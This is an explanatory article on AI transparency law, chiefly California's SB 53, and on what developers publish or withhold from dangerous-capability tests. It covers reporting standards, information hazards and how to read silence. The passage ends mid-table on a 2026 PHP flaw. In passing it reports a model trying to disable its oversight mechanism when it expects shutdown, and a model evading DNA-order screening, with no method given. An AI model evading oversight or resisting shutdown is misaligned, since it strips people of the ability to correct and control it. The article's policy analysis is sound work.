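# Mandatory AI transparency and secrecy about hazardous safety-test details

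## What AI developers are asked to disclose and what they hold back

AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish how they look for dangers in those models and what they do about them. The companies already publish much of this, but they withhold some details that may help people build weapons with a model's assistance or steal the model itself. In the United States, state law first addressed what companies must disclose and what they may withhold on September 29, 2025, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, no other state had yet enacted a statute specifically on frontier AI.

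A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. California law defines the term more precisely, by computing power. Under the enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a broadly trained, adaptable model whose developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it, including later fine-tuning. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filters that the developer puts around its own service.

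Developers and outside testers run dangerous capability evaluations on these models, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Some of these tests are exams, such as World-Class Bio, written by the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its 96 questions cover biology so specialized that only a handful of people in the world know the answers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 68%. That was higher than the score of every human expert who had taken the test, and about nine percentage points higher than that of OpenAI's previous flagship. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions for this work, so that the score would reflect what the model can do. Elicitation is the testers' term for the prompting, tools and extra training that draw out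 a model's full ability.

The comparison with people is inexact because experts often answer only some of the questions, as SecureBio (2026) explained when it tested the earlier GPT-5.5. A high exam score also does not mean that a novice could carry out the work. SecureBio's biologists, who also questioned Sol by hand, found that it still needed human input because of weaknesses in its judgement.

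Developers publish findings like these in a model report (also called a system card or model card), a document about a model's testing and risks that comes out with the model. The findings can trigger requirements under the developer's frontier AI framework, its published rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra, given the right tools, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This made Astra the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. The framework then required safeguards even for use inside the company,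 so OpenAI encrypted stored versions of the model and monitored all its work with tools.

### Four kinds of information

There are four kinds of disputed information: training data, test results, test methods together with the threat models behind them, and the security of model weights.

A California statute that predates SB 53 requires developers to post documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, according to the digest of existing law in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The main commercial ground for resisting such disclosure is trade secrecy. The law protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, provided its owner takes steps to keep it secret. In the Astra system card, OpenAI states in one sentence that its datasets were diverse and that it filtered them,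 partly to reduce personal information. This is a good example of omission, in which information never enters the published document, so readers see no gap. It doesn't prove a breach, because the documentation California requires does not have to appear in a system card.

There is also a safety argument for secrecy about data. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are AI developers. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* advises keeping private the specific data that made a model better at a biology test, citing misuse as well as proprietary concerns. It adds that developers may still wish to announce that they left a field such as virology out of the training data.

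Publishing test results in outline is less contested. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of them, and the Forum also wants headline scores and overall risk levels made public. Developers withhold the details of what a score implies for a real attack, and any finding that exposes a weakness they have not yet fixed. They cite information hazard, the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. SecureBio's published summary on Sol roughly follows this practice. It discloses that a version of the model without trained refusals could usually get past a commercial tool for screening DNA orders, but it does not name the method.

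Publishing even a single percentage can be contentious. SecureBio also reported that Sol, with its safeguards on, refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. The public has good reason to want this figure, but a malicious user could use it to choose which model to try. This is an attention hazard, a risk that comes from pointing ill-intentioned people to an idea, even without technical detail. The Forum advises against drawing undue attention to models with weak safeguards.

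Researchers press hardest for developers to disclose their test methods, because a score is of little use to readers who don't know how hard the test was. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard under which developers would describe how they ran each test and which threat model it informs. A threat model describes who might attack, by what route and with what help from the AI. The paper's invented example involves a small group with at most an undergraduate science education and about $15,000. Developers are willing to publish outlines of their threat models, but they fear that a full version would amount to a plan for an attack.

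The experts whom the Forum consulted disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation techniques, the methods testers use to draw out a model's abilities. Many wanted the techniques published, because a low score is poor evidence of safety if testers made little effort. But the same techniques could help a malicious user get more out of the model. The Forum found no consensus for publication and suggested a compromise in which developers disclose only rough measures of their effort, such as the number of hours they spent.

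SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. The objection to requiring more disclosure is that a thief who knows the defences can plan around them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nonetheless lists ten security controls and the attackers Anthropic does not claim to stop, including state-sponsored programs that specifically target the company. Anthropic visibly redacted some of the text about one control, the rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights, and gave public safety as the reason. It also redacted a whole appendix, leaving only the heading.

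### Three audiences

Few of the people who ask for this information want all of it on a public website. A developer can show a document to the public, to a vetted outsider such as an independent testing group, or to a government office, and much of the dispute is about which of them should see what. The Forum's guide sorts the material from biology tests in this way (it does not deal with the security of weights):

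| | Public | Trusted networks | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | At most, that the developer excluded certain data | Nothing specific | The specific data that improved biology scores |
| Test results | Accuracy, overall risk level, limits of the study | Detailed interpretation; word that a weakness exists, without the model's name or the method | How to exploit a particular model, until the developer fixes it or a set time passes, such as 12 months |
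| Methods and threat models | General design; a sample question without its hazardous details | Detailed methods, full threat models, elicitation | Private test sets; most detail on the gravest threats |

The middle column includes more groups than the word "trusted" suggests. It covers government agencies and selected researchers, but also key vendors and other AI developers, so a company's competitors can be given information withheld from its customers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* arrangement signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.

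What goes in each column also depends on the findings. Some experts told the Forum that a developer who claims a model *cannot* do something dangerous should show more of its evidence, because that evidence is less hazardous and outsiders need to check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall risk level. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they mean that the public record contains less detail as models get more dangerous, and the other two audiences have to do more of the checking.

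Vetted outsiders see a good deal of what developers withhold from the public. Anthropic says it redacts text from its risk reports if publishing it would increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive material without enough public benefit to justify that. For its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) showed every redacted passage to METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the material its reviewers had for a later report, which included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This access depended on Anthropic's cooperation. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement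 to address opponents' concerns.

The bill had called for public disclosure of risk assessments for models that developers use internally, either before releasing them or without ever releasing them. The same round of amendments replaced this with confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Business groups objected even to these summaries, arguing that criminals or foreign adversaries might gain access to them.

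A 2026 dispute between Representative Greg Casar and Anthropic was also about who should see the details. Casar had asked the company about three cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and committed to working with METR on an independent review, but it did not release the logs. Casar (2026) welcomed the review but called the company's answer insufficient. Anthropic had said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behavior, and Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs. He asked Anthropic to publish METR's findings in full. A private review by a competent outsider might well settle whether the claim is true, but Congress and the public would have to trust the reviewer.

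### Who wants what

Safety researchers and an AI company were among the supporters of SB 53, so support for disclosure is not limited to critics of AI companies. The bill's sponsors were Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, which both campaign on AI safety, and Economic Security California Action. Its supporters included Anthropic, the safety research group Redwood Research, the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media and Oakland Privacy. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it.

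Safety researchers from METR, SecureBio, the governance institute GovAI, Stanford's institute for human-centered AI and other organizations also wrote the STREAM standard, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM asks for far more detail about methods than developers usually give. It lets a developer leave out hazardous details if an independent party supplies an attestation, a public statement confirming that it has seen the withheld material and giving its conclusions.

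People with no product to protect also accept some secrecy. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, three academic and policy leaders. The group advised that developers can safely publish general details of a model's risks, but should disclose specific vulnerabilities with care, first warning those able to fix them. The three described their principle as "trust but verify" in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The final bill permits redactions, so every group that endorsed it endorsed a text that allows some secrecy, though they may not all have liked that clause.

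In arguing against SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association quoted the working group's advice as a warning about filing risk summaries with the state. The passage they quoted is about disclosing concrete vulnerabilities and contains no objection to giving a government office a confidential summary. The associations also objected to the bill's redaction rule, which requires developers who black out text to describe what kind of material is missing and why. They argued that it would be better not to require disclosure of trade secrets or security information in the first place. They were in effect asking that developers be allowed to omit this material instead of redacting it, which would leave readers unable to tell that anything was missing.

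## Why critics distrust safety claims with missing evidence

People who want disclosure laws worry that readers will trust a safety claim because they cannot see what evidence is missing. They argue that developers hold nearly all the evidence about what their models can do and gain when it looks reassuring. Outsiders cannot judge a reassuring conclusion unless they know how the developer tested the model, and when disclosure is voluntary, some developers publish a great deal and others almost nothing. They conclude that a claim with missing evidence deserves little trust and that the law should make developers supply the evidence. Someone could accept the rest of this argument but reject the legal requirement, because a badly designed law might lead developers to test less.

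### Who holds the evidence

Newsom's working group made the official case for disclosure in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report describes an information asymmetry in which AI companies know more than anyone else about their models' abilities and risks, and officials know mostly what the companies tell them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to carrying out SB 53, adds that lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. On this view, a disclosure law is partly a way to collect the evidence that later laws will need.

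One reply is that outsiders can test a released model themselves instead of taking the developer's word. Bommasani and colleagues partly agree. They think developers alone cannot fully understand such a new technology, and that thousands of outside testers would find things a company's staff miss. But they also cite research showing that companies' terms of service often prohibit this kind of testing, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection.

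Permission would not solve the whole problem. The public gets a model only after release, usually with its filters on, and SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol depended on OpenAI switching those filters off. The developer therefore controls the evidence for dangerous capability evaluations of models like this one. Still, a law can only make a developer disclose what it has made the effort to learn.

### The incentive to reassure

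AI companies need a return on their investment, and a finding that a model is dangerous can delay its release or force the company to pay for more safeguards. Haste adds to this pressure, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days to consider test results before a launch. They also note that a company can mislead readers without printing anything false by reporting only how a model scored with its safeguards on. That score can be well below what an attacker would get after breaking the safeguards.

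Yet developers also publish alarming results. OpenAI reported that when a test led its o1 model to expect a shutdown, the model tried to disable its oversight mechanism 5% of the time. OpenAI also announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A company has some reason to be candid if it wants governments and large customers to believe its other statements. The incentive to reassure is therefore one of several, and a reader who sees only the company's conclusion cannot tell how it weighed them.

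Critics cite other industries to show the harm that missing evidence can do. The best-known case that McCaslin and colleagues list is Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions testing with diesel cars that recognized the official test and ran cleaner during it than on the road. The case mainly supports independent testing, not the publication of test methods, because the test was already compulsory and its method was public. Engineers outside the company exposed the difference by measuring emissions on real roads. An AI developer could mislead readers in a similar way, even without fraud, by testing only the safeguarded version of a model and not saying which version it tested. Readers might then take the score as a measure of the model's full ability.

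The painkiller Vioxx is a closer match. According to McCaslin and colleagues, its maker, Merck, purposely obscured worrying data for the five years before it withdrew the drug, and many patients ran a substantial risk of heart disease as a result. Critics suspect that AI developers, like Merck, have evidence that they show outsiders only in part. But the law already required Merck to run clinical trials and get a regulator's approval, so compulsory evidence failed to protect people in this case. Merck also had no safety reason for secrecy, since nobody could have used its data to cause heart attacks, whereas an AI developer that withholds a question about a dangerous pathogen may have such a reason.

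Bommasani and colleagues rely more on the examples of tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. But outside scientists reached the same conclusions about both industries with their own data, and the concealment delayed action without hiding the truth permanently. Outsiders have no comparable data on an unreleased model, and they can't compile death rates for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. In this respect, the tobacco and oil cases understate how much depends on the developer's honesty.

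The critics picked all these examples because the companies deceived people, so the examples prove that a company can hide a danger for years but are weak evidence of how often companies do. McCaslin and colleagues offer them as warnings and do not accuse any AI developer of rigging a test.

### What a reader needs to know about a test

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a small example of a conclusion that readers cannot check. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at attacking three simulated computer networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three. Anthropic nonetheless judged that it had ruled out dangerous abilities, and the essay says the reasoning from the scores to that judgement is very unclear. The essay also argues that developers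 often underestimate their models, for instance by withholding a tool that real users would supply or by counting a wrongly formatted answer as a failure.

The idea of a standard document for such matters came from AI ethics. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues proposed the model card. (One of the seven, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, later helped write the California report.) Developers took up the format widely, but it left them free to decide how much to explain about each test. STREAM, which came out in August 2025, is an attempt to close that gap for chemistry and biology. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

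| Category | Criteria | What a full-credit entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model behind the test, the scores that would rule danger in or out, and a sample question with any hazardous parts redacted |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how people or software graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
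| Model performance | 3 | Scores with margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How qualified people did on the same test, with their time limit and motivation, or a reason for having no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, the results that would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, and any disagreement among staff |

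Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth a whole point. For a test score, the minimum includes an average and a margin of error. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate full credit with an invented model called Apex 2.7, which averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, and reaches 68.8% on its best run. A further entry reports that it scores 63.7% with extra tools, more computing time and the best of five attempts. Another sample entry in the paper treats any score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. These entries illustrate different criteria, but if that threshold were applied to Apex 2.7, its average would count as strong evidence that it lacks this skill, while its 63.7% score would not. A developer who reported only "47%" would therefore omit the result that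 matters most, even though the figure is accurate.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could earn every point with a badly designed test if the report described it well enough for readers to see the flaws, and a dangerous model could have an excellent report. The standard also covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), not red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, or uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a difficult task.

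McCaslin and colleagues concede that even full disclosure may not let anyone repeat a test, because the developer might have used a private version of the model or private questions. This is a more basic objection to the demand for methods, but readers can learn a lot without repeating a test. If they know that the model had no tools, or that the developer ran the test once, they can discount a low score accordingly.

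### Three model reports from 2025

In October 2025 three of STREAM's authors, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The reports had all been published between April and June of that year, before STREAM existed. Two of the authors graded most of the tests independently, though only one person did the first grading of the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements, by vote if necessary. The three sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered objections before finishing. But they were applying their own rubric, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

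The paper describes a standard with 28 criteria but counts results out of 23, because some criteria are alternatives and at most 23 can apply to one test. Three criteria apply if people grade the test, and three others apply if software grades it. Another three apply if the developer compares the model with people, and two different ones apply if it doesn't. Removing the three unused grading criteria and the two for tests without a human comparison leaves 23. A multiple-choice test needs neither set of grading criteria, so without a human comparison it has only 19.

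Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more tests in the three reports, and eight were met in full. Individual tests met far fewer. In the o3 report, a test of laboratory protocols met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and a set of long-form questions about biological risk met 8 of 22. No test in the Opus 4 report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19. By McCaslin and colleagues' strict standard, a report allows proper independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, and none of the three came close.

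No report met the remaining seven criteria even partly. Of these, Reed and colleagues single out three: example questions, a full account of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what results would have led the company to a different conclusion about the model. Omitting the last is probably the most damaging and the hardest to excuse, because if a company never says what a dangerous result would look like, readers can't tell whether the test could have produced one. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how they would combine into a verdict. Omitting example questions is easier to excuse, because they might reveal something hazardous or leak into the training data of later models. Reed and colleagues answer that one partly redacted question carries little risk of either. They would have welcomed one for a private Anthropic test of 33 questions about biological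 weapons, because readers couldn't tell whether the test required planning or only recalling facts.

Some missing details were available elsewhere. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on three more. That is a rather different picture from steady progress over earlier models, though one comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. STREAM gives no credit for facts printed in another document, which is fair because it is more convenient for readers to have them in one place, but it means that failing a criterion does not prove secrecy.

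The virology test also shows that the choice of question format can hide an improvement from one model to the next. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared no better at virology. SecureBio recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When it tested the two models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

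The lower numbers do not mean that the models knew less than OpenAI had reported. A model can often find one right answer by spotting the most plausible option, but to find them all it has to judge each option correctly. Suppose a question has five options and a model judges each independently with 81% accuracy. It gets the whole question right 0.81⁵ of the time, or about 35%. At 85% accuracy the figure is about 44%. So a modest improvement in judgement, which the easier format may hide because the models have already reached its ceiling, becomes plain in the harder one. (The five options are only for illustration.)

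OpenAI did not conceal anything here. Its report named the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation afterwards. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, which may account for part of the difference. But without an explanation of what the format could and couldn't detect, the score was misleading, and most readers would have missed the improvement.

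### How uneven reporting is now

Reed and colleagues deliberately chose three of the most detailed reports of their time. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers more companies and more subjects, including training data, computing power and effects on society. The latest edition compares 13 companies on 100 indicators, according to its home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average score was 37 points in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Those two companies disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they try to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

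The fall from 58 to 40 is not a reliable measure of decline, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney. Leaving out those two, which scored lowest, would raise the average only to about 45, so they explain a small part of the drop. The rest could come from the stricter indicators, the other new companies or a real decline in transparency. The spread of scores from 14 to 95 is better evidence for the critics than the trend, because the researchers scored every company on the same indicators in the same year.

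The index also does not measure how developers report on models released in 2026. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the scores cover o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and their contemporaries. Some newer documents give more detail. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model whose weights Meta released, lists the prompt, sampling settings and output limit for each model tested. It also gives 95% confidence intervals for the biology results and states that each hacking challenge allowed ten attempts of up to 15 minutes. SecureBio's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol likewise gave the number of questions, a comparison with human experts and the state of the filters. Reed and colleagues had found much of this information missing or patchy a year earlier.

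Meta's good reporting on Code World Model makes its safety claims easier to challenge. Its main argument for releasing the weights was that the model performed at or below the level of other open models. In one set of hacking tests, for example, it solved 10 of 40 challenges, while the others solved between 7 and 11. McCaslin and colleagues warn that developers can use such comparisons to justify each release by the one before, while the absolute level of danger rises. Meta also disclosed that it had not tested a version retrained for malicious purposes, although anyone with the weights could try to make one. The model was fairly small and Meta had little to hide, so a more dangerous model would be a harder test of its openness.

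Other surveys find the same unevenness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies on their commitments to share test results. Scores ranged from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic highest, OpenAI and Microsoft at 64%, and Google DeepMind at 43%. The gap is wider for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Researchers examined 30 agents for the AI Agent Index and found that developers had published agent-specific safety documents for only four, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

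One objection to these rankings is that they reward disclosure, and a company could be careful without disclosing much. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall and OpenAI first for risk assessment, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the seven reviewers relied largely on public material and a survey, which four of the nine companies did not return. All three failing companies were among those four. The institute has also long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, which may have influenced its index. The grades alone don't show whether the failing companies are less safe or just less communicative. Treating their silence as a bad sign requires some idea of why companies stay silent.

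### What silence tells a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what that idea should contain. Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous and that their developers always withhold the results. Suppose also that developers withhold the results for 30% of harmless models, perhaps because they are busy or because their lawyers are cautious. The probability that a model is dangerous, given silence, is then

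P(dangerous | silent) = (0.20 × 1) ÷ (0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.20 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.45

In a group of 100 models, 20 dangerous models and 24 harmless ones have silent developers. A reader who learns that a model's developer is silent should therefore raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 45%. That is a large increase, but the model is still more likely to be harmless.

The result depends heavily on how often developers of harmless models stay silent. If they withheld only 5% of results, silence would mean an 83% chance that the model is dangerous. An economic theory, often called unravelling, explains how a market might reach such a low rate. Developers with the best results publish them to stand out, which makes the remaining silent group look worse, so the next best publish too, until only the worst have a reason to keep quiet. No law would be necessary if, as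 the theory assumes, publishing costs nothing, nobody can lie and readers know the developer has results to publish.

A legitimate excuse for silence stops this process. If developers can plausibly say that publication would help attackers, those with harmless models lose less by staying quiet, so more of them will. Suppose they now withhold 60% of their results. There are then 48 harmless silent models for every 20 dangerous ones, and the probability of danger given silence falls to 29%. If every developer withheld everything, it would be 20%, and readers could infer nothing from silence. The excuse therefore helps even developers who have no right to it, because when more harmless models go unreported, silence is weaker evidence of danger.

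Missing results can be a sign of danger even when the developer's reason for withholding them is honest. Results from a dangerous model are more likely to contain something hazardous, so even scrupulous developers will withhold them more often. If that reason applied to every dangerous model and to 30% of harmless ones, the answer would again be 45%, even if every developer acted in good faith. A reader might then be right to worry about the model but have no reason to think less of the company.

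The assumption that developers always hide danger is too harsh, as OpenAI showed with Astra. If they hid it half the time, silence would imply a 29% chance of danger even with no safety excuse. The calculation also treats silence as all or nothing, but real reports include some details and omit others, so it makes more sense to apply it to each detail. The risk of misuse may excuse withholding an elicitation technique, but it's hard to see how an attacker would benefit from a margin of error or the number of questions, so their absence needs another explanation. It may be carelessness, as it seems to have been when the Gemini report left out human scores that anyone could look up.

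### Whether a law would improve matters

Forced disclosure could reduce testing. A developer who must publish every result can avoid a bad one by not running the test, or by running it with little effort, and the public would then know less than before. STREAM partly addresses this by requiring developers to say so and explain why if they tried no alternative testing conditions or made no comparison with people, which makes the missing test visible. A law could go further and require certain tests, but it is hard to write a rule that makes people search thoroughly for something they would rather not find. This is one reason critics care so much about elicitation. SB 53 is too recent to show how serious the problem is in practice.

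Companies that disclose more can also draw more criticism, as happened in the critics' own work. Reed and colleagues itemized the faults of three companies that had published a good deal, while others escaped because they had released no report for their leading models or had written too little to grade. If this pattern continues, companies will learn to disclose less. This disadvantage of the voluntary system is partly an argument for a mandate, which would stop companies from benefiting by staying silent. Bommasani and colleagues expect public, verified evidence of good practice to protect careful companies from lawsuits and lead companies to compete on safety. That may happen, provided courts and customers can distinguish a company that found a problem because it looked hard from one whose product is unusually dangerous.

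In the United States, mandatory reports also raise a free-speech question. Bommasani and colleagues explain that courts are more likely to accept a disclosure requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome to provide. Question counts and confidence intervals seem to fit that description. STREAM's last category calls for a judgement about risk, a forecast and an account of internal disagreements, which look much more like opinions. Some of the information that readers need most may therefore be the hardest to require by law.

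The objection that disclosure is too burdensome is weaker. Companies already have much of the information, and Reed and colleagues found that some gaps could be filled by copying a few details from a published paper. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that AI companies could reveal more now with little or no loss of security or competitive advantage. The comparison of the three reports partly supports them. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company had already published adequate information about at least one test, which makes it harder for a rival to claim that the same kind of detail is always too sensitive to publish.

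Some of the most serious doubts come from people who think disclosure asks too little of companies. Bommasani and colleagues discuss scholars who warn of "transparency washing", in which the pursuit of openness replaces real change. A published report does not compensate anyone for harm or stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The California report replies that journalists, researchers and officials can put public information to use, especially if there is a plan for acting on it. However, Stanford's researchers, who have ranked developers publicly since 2023, concluded in 2025 that openness still depended mainly on how much each company chose to value it. This suggests that embarrassment alone does little to change companies' behaviour, which supports both a legal duty to disclose and the sceptics' doubts about publicity.

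Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency is necessary but insufficient, and they also want independent testing and whistleblower protection. Companies' voluntary commitments are weakest on independent testing. All 12 companies assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored zero on committing to let outside testers report their findings independently and without suppression.

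## When publishing a test detail could help an attacker

A developer's best excuse for leaving evidence out of a model report is that the detail could help someone carry out an attack. Outsiders can rarely check this directly, because they would have to read the detail. They can still ask what harm the developer has in mind and whether that kind of detail could cause it.

### What counts as an information hazard

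In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by what is shared. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, since a competent person can often work out the specifics and may only need to learn that the thing is possible. An attention hazard can come from information that is already public, because an attacker has to search among countless ways to do harm, and pointing out the most promising ones shortens the search.

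A model report can contain all of these. A working method for getting past a model's filters is data. Reporting that a model gave useful help with a task experts had thought was beyond it conveys an idea, and reporting a low refusal rate, like GPT-5.6 Sol's, draws attention.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard does not specify who suffers the harm. His catalogue includes an intellectual property hazard, in which a rival firm obtains a company's secrets, and an embarrassment hazard. A company that hid an embarrassing test result could therefore say, correctly in Bostrom's sense, that it was avoiding an information hazard. Bostrom does set aside cases where the harm is justified, as when information helps the police arrest a criminal. A test result that leads a regulator to delay a dangerous model harms the developer in much the same way. If the term is to justify secrecy to the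 public, it has to mean a danger to people outside the company.

Testers also keep details secret to keep their results accurate. SecureBio bars companies from training models on its questions, because a model that has seen the answers will get a misleadingly high score. It withholds the answers to its private tests from the companies and reports only overall results, so that developers can't work on particular questions. It also adds canary strings, distinctive text that makes leaked questions easier to trace.

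The reasons differ mainly in who must not see the detail:

| Reason for secrecy | Who must not see it | Harm if they do | When the reason lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | People who might attack | An attack becomes likelier or worse | When someone fixes the weakness, or attackers have the detail anyway |
| Commercial secrecy | Competitors | They copy valuable work | When competitors have caught up |
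| Embarrassment | Customers, investors, officials | They think less of the developer | When the facts come out |
| Test contamination | Developers and their training data | Later scores are too high | When testers retire the questions |

Outsiders can use these differences as a rough check on a developer's stated reason for secrecy. If the developer freely shares a detail with rival companies, the detail is probably not a commercial secret. If it refuses to show the detail in confidence to a vetted biosecurity group, fear of terrorists is probably not its only reason. But several reasons can apply to the same detail. An elicitation technique, for example, might help an attacker, interest a competitor and reveal how little effort the testers made.

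### The case for withholding, and the bird flu dispute

The argument for withholding a hazardous detail depends on three claims: that the detail adds to what an attacker could find anyway, that a capable attacker would use it, and that defenders can still benefit if the developer shares the detail with a smaller group. Biologists argued over all three in 2011 and 2012.

Laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 seldom infects people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others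 repeat the experiments.

The board wanted those details to reach scientists with a legitimate need for them, but officials found no workable way to give them to the laboratories in many countries that watch for dangerous changes in bird flu while keeping everyone else out. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored publishing the full papers after a delay. In March the board considered revised versions, which explained the limits of the danger more clearly. Ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air, for example, had not died from it. The board also heard new evidence that knowing the mutations would help with surveillance. It then supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's, and both appeared by the end of June.

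By then secrecy could have protected only the data. Fouchier had described the result at a conference in September 2011, and the dispute had put the story in newspapers around the world, so anyone interested could already learn that it was possible. No attack based on the papers has come to light since, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe. If publication had added a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, there would still almost certainly have been none.

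### The PHP leak of October 2026

A software emergency in October 2026 provides better evidence, because several companies were recording attacks as the news spread. Researchers had found two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, that could let a stranger take over a server. The PHP team had sent fixes in confidence to the firms that package the software and planned to release them publicly on October 22. On October 20 the flaws' catalogue numbers appeared on a public forum, and the team moved the release up by a day. Most of the timeline below comes from *PHP2Shell* by Fastly, a company that filters web traffic, and the Amazon entries come from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

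| October 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17th | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt to exploit the flaws |
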